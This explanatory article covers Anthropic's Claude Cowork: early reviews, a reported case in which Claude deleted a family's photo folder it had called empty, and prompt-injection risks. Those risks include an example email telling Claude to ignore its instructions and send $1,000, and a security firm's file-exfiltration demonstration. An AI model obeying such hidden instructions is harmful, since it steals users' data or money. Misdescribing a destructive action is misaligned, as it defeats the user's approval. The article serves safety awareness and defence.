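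Her slides caused more alarm, because HTML files (web pages) appeared in the list while she waited for a presentation. "I didn't want HTML, I wanted slides!" she wrote, according to *Claude Cowork Review*. She was still glad she hadn't had to open PowerPoint herself.

Nothing had gone wrong in either test. Programmers like to see intermediate files because they can inspect them when a result looks odd. An office worker is more likely to wonder whether the extra file is important, whether it is safe to delete, and whether to email it with the report. In this case, the extra file was the program that had made the Word document, and it was safe to ignore because the document worked without it.

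Other parts of Cowork were also hard to understand without technical knowledge. When a command failed, Vo saw technical error messages that she found scary. Zvi quoted a post by Dean W. Ball, another early user, who reported that Cowork labelled its commands "using bash" or just "command". Bash is a program that runs typed commands, so most office workers would have learned from the label only that something was happening. Vo also thought Cowork asked for approval too often.

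Zvi suggested that Anthropic put the technical files in a subfolder where most people wouldn't notice them, and add a setting for those who wanted more detail. That seems right, because people confused by the files would never look for the setting. Users could do something similar by ending a request with "Put only the finished document in this folder, and keep your working files somewhere else." The move to Anthropic's servers has since removed most of the clutter, because sessions there don't keep working files.

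A few faults were ordinary interface bugs. The "View File" button didn't work on Vo's Word document, although she could open the document from Claude's message. Willison couldn't work out how to close the sidebar, which squeezed his page of animated encouragements into a thin column. He expected Anthropic to fix this quickly, and there was a button above the page for opening it in his web browser.

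### Whom the first version suited

Vo thought Cowork gave better results than chat, despite its faults, but she couldn't say who it was for. She thought it showed too much of its workings for beginners, while experts could do more with Claude Code. She wrote that it sat in "the fuzzy middle" and that Anthropic would have to design for one group or the other to win new users. She doubted that any Max subscriber with a Mac who knew what to do with an agent would choose a limited app over the terminal.

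Apart from the bugs, she objected that technical people assume everyone wants an agent and that only the interface stops them from using one. In her view, most people want to save time, make money or avoid getting fired, so a company should find a job that people already hate doing and give them a button for it. Cowork's opening screen had a few such buttons, but the one Vo pressed led to the calendar that wouldn't connect.

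In Every's 13 January review, the two testers, Shipper and Kieran Klaassen, each rated the concept green and the execution yellow. Klaassen called the interface "janky" but said he knew of no other company attempting the same thing. The review predicted that "the execution will catch up" to the idea of handing work to an agent.

Every's reviewers agreed with Vo that the interface was rough and that beginners would struggle. Vo blamed the struggle on stray files and technical messages, which Anthropic could hide, but Every's reviewers blamed it on habits learned from chatbots, which a cleaner interface wouldn't change.

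They also disagreed about experts. Klaassen programmed in Claude Code but said he would use Cowork to brainstorm about products. Toback had years of experience with the terminal and called it "a real win" not to need it. Vo doubted that such people existed. But Toback thought that anyone who only wanted a script or a document to use elsewhere would get nearly the same thing from Claude in a browser.

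There was less evidence about beginners, because few of them paid for Max. John Wittle, whom Zvi quoted, said his mother had taken to Cowork enthusiastically after having trouble with an earlier way of letting Claude control a computer. She is only one person, and her son apparently knew a lot about such tools. But most published opinions about what beginners would think of Cowork, including Vo's, came from people who weren't beginners.

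Vo's criticism was fair for the version she tried. Someone with no technical background could easily have run into a broken connector, a JavaScript file and an incomprehensible error message in one afternoon. Every's prediction has held up better than Vo's doubts about the audience. By May, Anthropic's study found people using Cowork far more for business operations than for software development, although by then Cowork had projects, scheduled tasks and a much lower starting price. Anthropic also largely made the choice Vo had asked for when it merged Cowork with chat, where beginners already were, and left Claude Code as a separate product for programmers.

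## Risks to files and data, and the safeguards

Cowork posed two main risks to its users. Claude could misread a request and damage files, or an attacker could trick it with instructions hidden in something it read, an attack called prompt injection. These risks need different precautions. A backup, for example, lets the user recover a file deleted by mistake, but it doesn't help if an attacker has copied a confidential contract.

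### Damage by mistake

Anthropic warned about both risks in its launch post, and VentureBeat thought it unusual for a product announcement to give them so much space. A request to tidy a folder can lead to deletions even if it doesn't mention them, as in Anthropic's own desktop example, so the warning that Claude could delete files "if it's instructed to" sounds more reassuring than it should.

In the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's launch post, one commenter pointed out that people can usually reverse a change to code, but not most changes to ordinary files. Tools for saving earlier versions of a folder already existed, as others replied, but Cowork didn't use them, and most office workers wouldn't have set one up themselves. The first commenter also expected to hear of many parents, students and colleagues who had ruined their computers. That went too far, because the virtual machine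 protected the rest of the Mac, but a single folder can hold most of a person's important files.

The best-documented loss happened on 7 February 2026, after Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Claude asked for permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. Cowork then deleted a folder of photos his wife had taken over 15 years, including pictures of their children and of friends' weddings. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at more than 15,000.

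Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude admitted the mistake. While reorganising the photos, it had run a script containing `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Claude had thought the target was "a separate empty folder", but it was the existing `photos` folder.

Claude didn't explain how it had confused the two. One possible cause is that Linux, where Claude ran its commands, normally treats `Photos` and `photos` as different folders, while a Mac normally treats them as the same one. A script that made one and then removed the other would delete the only copy. Nobody has confirmed this, but such a mistake can be hard to spot in a sensible plan.

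The photos weren't in the Trash, because files deleted by typed command don't go there. Davidov couldn't recover them with Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, or with ordinary recovery software. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photos back. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* lists "Recently Deleted" in iCloud Drive and "Data Recovery" for files from other apps. This works only for files that were in iCloud, and only within the 30 days.

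AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* (2026) describes the deletion as alleged, and the account is based on Davidov's own posts and screenshot. It is still credible because its details are consistent and he had little to gain from looking careless. However, a single account doesn't show how often such losses happened. Reviewers reported no similar loss in their folder-sorting tests, but they ran only a few.

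In a similar accident reported in November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He recovered them from Dropbox. This may not have happened in Cowork, but newer models evidently still delete files by mistake, even when the task doesn't involve deleting anything.

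An overwritten file can be harder to notice than a deleted folder, because it keeps its name and location. If Claude replaces a good spreadsheet with a bad one, the owner may not open it until the last good backup is gone.

### Precautions before a task

Anthropic's advice was to limit Cowork to a single folder and keep separate backups, as ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Anthropic Claude Cowork* reported. For a task that changes files, a careful user would take these steps in order:

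1. Copy the folder to a place Cowork can't reach, such as an external disk, and open a few files to make sure the copy works.
2. Move sensitive files out of the original. Anthropic names financial documents, passwords and other login details, and personal records.
3. Forbid deletion in the request.
4. Ask for a plan, and read it before Claude changes anything.

The first step matters most, because it works whatever the cause of the damage. Connecting the copy instead of the original is even safer. If Claude ruins the copy, the user can delete it and make another. This takes more disk space, and the user has to swap the folders afterwards, but it is worth it to protect 15 years of photographs.

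For the third step, "don't delete anything" is a good start, but it leaves Claude to decide whether an empty folder counts as anything. A fuller version might read:

> Don't delete or overwrite anything, including empty folders and temporary files. If two files have the same name, keep both. Put whatever you would remove in a folder called "To review" and give me a list.

This covers the step that apparently went wrong for Davidov, where Claude treated the folder it was removing as empty. But it is only an instruction, and although Claude will probably follow it, a faulty script can still violate it.

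It helps to look for "clean up", "merge", "replace" and "remove duplicates" in the plan, since each can involve losing a file. The user can ask which files or folders would disappear. Reading the plan catches misunderstandings, such as Claude treating old tax returns as clutter, but not mistakes in the script that carries it out. For a large folder, it therefore makes sense to try the job on 20 files first.

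If files go missing, the user should stop the task, leave the folder alone and check the backup and any syncing service the same day. Davidov's advice was stricter: "Don't let it touch anything that is hard to repair."

### How hidden instructions work

A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a document as text. Anthropic trains Claude to follow the request and treat the document only as something to read, but Claude has to tell them apart and can mistake one for the other. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of their email. In one of the messages, an attacker tells Claude to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000. If the attack succeeds, Claude tries to make the payment.

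In a chat without files or tools, the same message could do little more than spoil the summary. Willison calls the combination that makes theft possible the "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, it reads text from outsiders, and it can send data out. If any one of the three is missing, an attacker can't steal much.

Cowork could have all three in a single task, depending on what the user asked for:

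| Task | Private data | Text from outsiders | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the family's own photos, with no web access | Yes | No | No |
| Research hotel prices, with an empty folder connected | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compare a confidential contract with a supplier's website | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Files already on the computer can also contain text from outsiders. A commenter on Hacker News cited tax guidance and documents that a homeowners' association posts on Facebook. He argued that people have learned to be suspicious of a program from a stranger but are less wary of a PDF. A downloads folder consists largely of files that other people made, often stored next to bank statements and contracts, so Anthropic's first example of a job for Cowork already combined two of the three conditions.

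Willison thought the ability to send data out was the best condition to remove. Without it, an attacker could still damage files in the connected folder or distort Claude's answers, for instance by making it report German sales as 10% lower than they were, but couldn't steal data. Another commenter replied that removing it would rule out many useful functions, because even fetching a web page involves sending a request. Willison agreed, and said it was really hard to build a general agent for people without technical knowledge.

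Anthropic now describes two conditions instead of three: Claude can read material from sources the user doesn't trust, and it can take actions that would harm the user. This account is broader because it also covers harms such as a payment or a deleted file. Willison's is more useful for deciding whether to connect a folder of contracts, because it separates the data at risk from how that data could leak.

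### Anthropic's defences and Willison's objection

On its safety page in February, Anthropic listed two defences against prompt injection. It trained Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, even when they looked urgent or official. It also used classifiers, programs that scan incoming text for likely attacks before the text can influence Claude. Willison mentions a third defence, which he learned about from Boris Cherny. When Claude fetched a web page, it received a summary instead of the full text, which would presumably leave out some hidden instructions.

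Limits on the virtual machine's internet access also helped, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that the browser, with the user's logged-in accounts, ran outside the virtual machine. Anthropic strongly advised against using Claude in Chrome for anything involving sensitive information.

All these defences make an attack less likely to work, and none can rule one out. Willison gave Anthropic credit for saying so. He objected to the advice it gave users on launch day, which had four parts:

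- keep sensitive files, such as financial documents, out of Cowork's reach;
- limit Claude in Chrome to trusted sites;
- extend Claude's internet access only to trusted sites;
- watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

A person can decide the first three before starting. Willison thought it unfair to ask the fourth of people who aren't programmers. A commenter on Hacker News compared it to telling people not to click on suspicious links, and expected it to work about as well. Another defended Anthropic by saying that Max subscribers were probably at least semi-technical, but that argument stopped applying four days later, when Anthropic opened Cowork to the $20 plan.

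By February, Anthropic had made the advice more concrete. It said users shouldn't expect to check every command, but should ask whether Claude was opening files or websites they hadn't mentioned, or doing more than they had requested. An office worker can understand these questions but can't always answer them. In Willison's test, Claude made 44 searches, and spotting an odd one among them takes patience as well as knowledge.

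A bigger problem with the advice was that Anthropic sold Cowork as something people could leave to work while they did other things, and users who were away couldn't watch for suspicious actions. An attack could also be over in seconds. Willison's objection therefore applied to experts too, at least when they used Cowork as Anthropic intended.

Anthropic's advice to keep financial documents away from Cowork was sound but hard to reconcile with the product's purpose, since Anthropic also suggested using it to turn receipts into an expense spreadsheet. Few people know exactly what is on their desktop, yet in Anthropic's example of tidying one, the user grants Cowork access to the desktop or a folder.

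### The January security finding

Two days after the launch, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal a user's files from Cowork, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The demonstration did not target a real customer.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes PromptArmor as saying that Anthropic had known of the weakness in an earlier product since the previous autumn and had acknowledged it without fixing it.

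PromptArmor made the same objection as Willison and added that Anthropic was leaving users to protect their sensitive files while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops. That criticism seems fair. Prompt injection in general is an unsolved problem, and nobody could expect Anthropic to solve it before releasing a preview. But when outsiders have already reported a specific weakness, the company can fix it before inviting less technical people to connect their files.

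### Approval prompts

Anthropic's launch post also said that Claude would ask before taking any significant action. Testers complained that it asked too often. Felix Rieseberg worried that people would stop reading the requests, which was one of his reasons for using a virtual machine.

Rieseberg told Latent Space that making an agent completely safe through approvals would require the user to approve every word it typed, so the user might as well do the typing. He wanted people to be able to hand over a job and walk away, with several imperfect protections in place so that one might catch what another missed.

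The virtual machine didn't protect Davidov's photos because they were among the files he had given Cowork to organise. The approval prompt didn't save them either. Claude asked to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov reasonably agreed, but Claude hadn't noticed its own mistake, so its description of what it intended to do couldn't warn him.

Approval prompts are more useful when they are rare and include facts that a program has checked. Most people learn nothing from "Allow this command?", but almost anyone would have stopped at "Delete the folder Photos, which contains 15,000 files?" Asking for approval also works well at points that people already treat as important, such as the payment page where WIRED's cinema booking stopped.

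Refusing could also cause trouble. The employee of a small regulated company who backed Felix Rieseberg on Hacker News said the employees who got stuck were those who had paid attention to their security training. If an employee clicked "No", or the prompt ended up behind another window, there was no clear way to bring it back, and Claude might fail without a message or run forever.

The measures available to an early user covered the two risks unevenly:

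| Measure | Damage by mistake | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the folder | Lets the user recover the files | Restores damaged files, but can't undo a theft |
| Keeping sensitive files out | Protects those files | Leaves less to steal |
| Forbidding deletion in the request | Makes it less likely | Little help, since the attacker is trying to override the request |
| Reading the plan | Catches misunderstandings | Little help, since Claude may meet the hidden text later |
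| Virtual machine | Protects files outside the connected folder | Limits what an attacker can reach |
| Claude's training and the classifiers | No help | Stop some attacks |
| Approval prompts | Help if the user reads them and the description is right | The same |

Backing up files and keeping sensitive ones where Claude can't access them give the most protection for the least effort. Both work even if Claude makes a mistake or the user isn't paying attention.

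### The deletion prompt and the three modes

Anthropic's safety page didn't mention a rule about deletion in February, but the company has since added one. It says that Claude now needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes any file, and the user has to select "Allow". A prompt is most useful at this step because the user can't reverse the deletion. It might not have saved Davidov's photos, though, because he might also have approved the removal of a folder that Claude called empty.

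The rule covers only permanent deletion, so Claude may overwrite a document without asking the user first. It also doesn't apply when Claude operates the computer by clicking and typing on the screen, a feature that didn't exist in January. Claude can then use any app the user has approved to open, change or delete files outside the connected folders.

For other actions, such as using a connector, users can now choose how much Claude asks:

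| Mode | Earlier name | What happens before an action |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Ask before acting | Claude asks the user to allow or deny it |
| Auto | None | An automated check looks for signs of danger, such as data theft or prompt injection, and blocks unsafe actions |
| Skip | Act without asking | Claude goes ahead without a check |

Auto is Anthropic's attempt to deal with approval fatigue by having software do the routine checking. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the job or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step. Anthropic says the check can miss risky actions.

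Settings for individual connectors can override the mode. If a user has marked an action "Always allow", Auto doesn't check it unless the connector labels it as destructive. A newer setting, "Always ask", makes Claude ask each time before it takes a chosen action, such as sending email, even in Skip mode. Anthropic warns that the setting covers only that action, and that Claude may be able to get the same information through a different action.

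The merged version of chat and Cowork offers only Auto and Manual. Anthropic is making Auto the default for individual and Team plans, while Enterprise plans start in Manual in most places. Auto seems a reasonable default for everyday work, given how readily people approve prompts. Anthropic recommends Manual for sensitive files or accounts, for tools or websites the user hasn't tried before, and for anything hard to undo, such as a purchase or a message. Scheduled tasks need more caution because they can run while nobody is watching. Anthropic advises starting with simple summaries and not scheduling tasks that open sensitive files, send messages or spend money.
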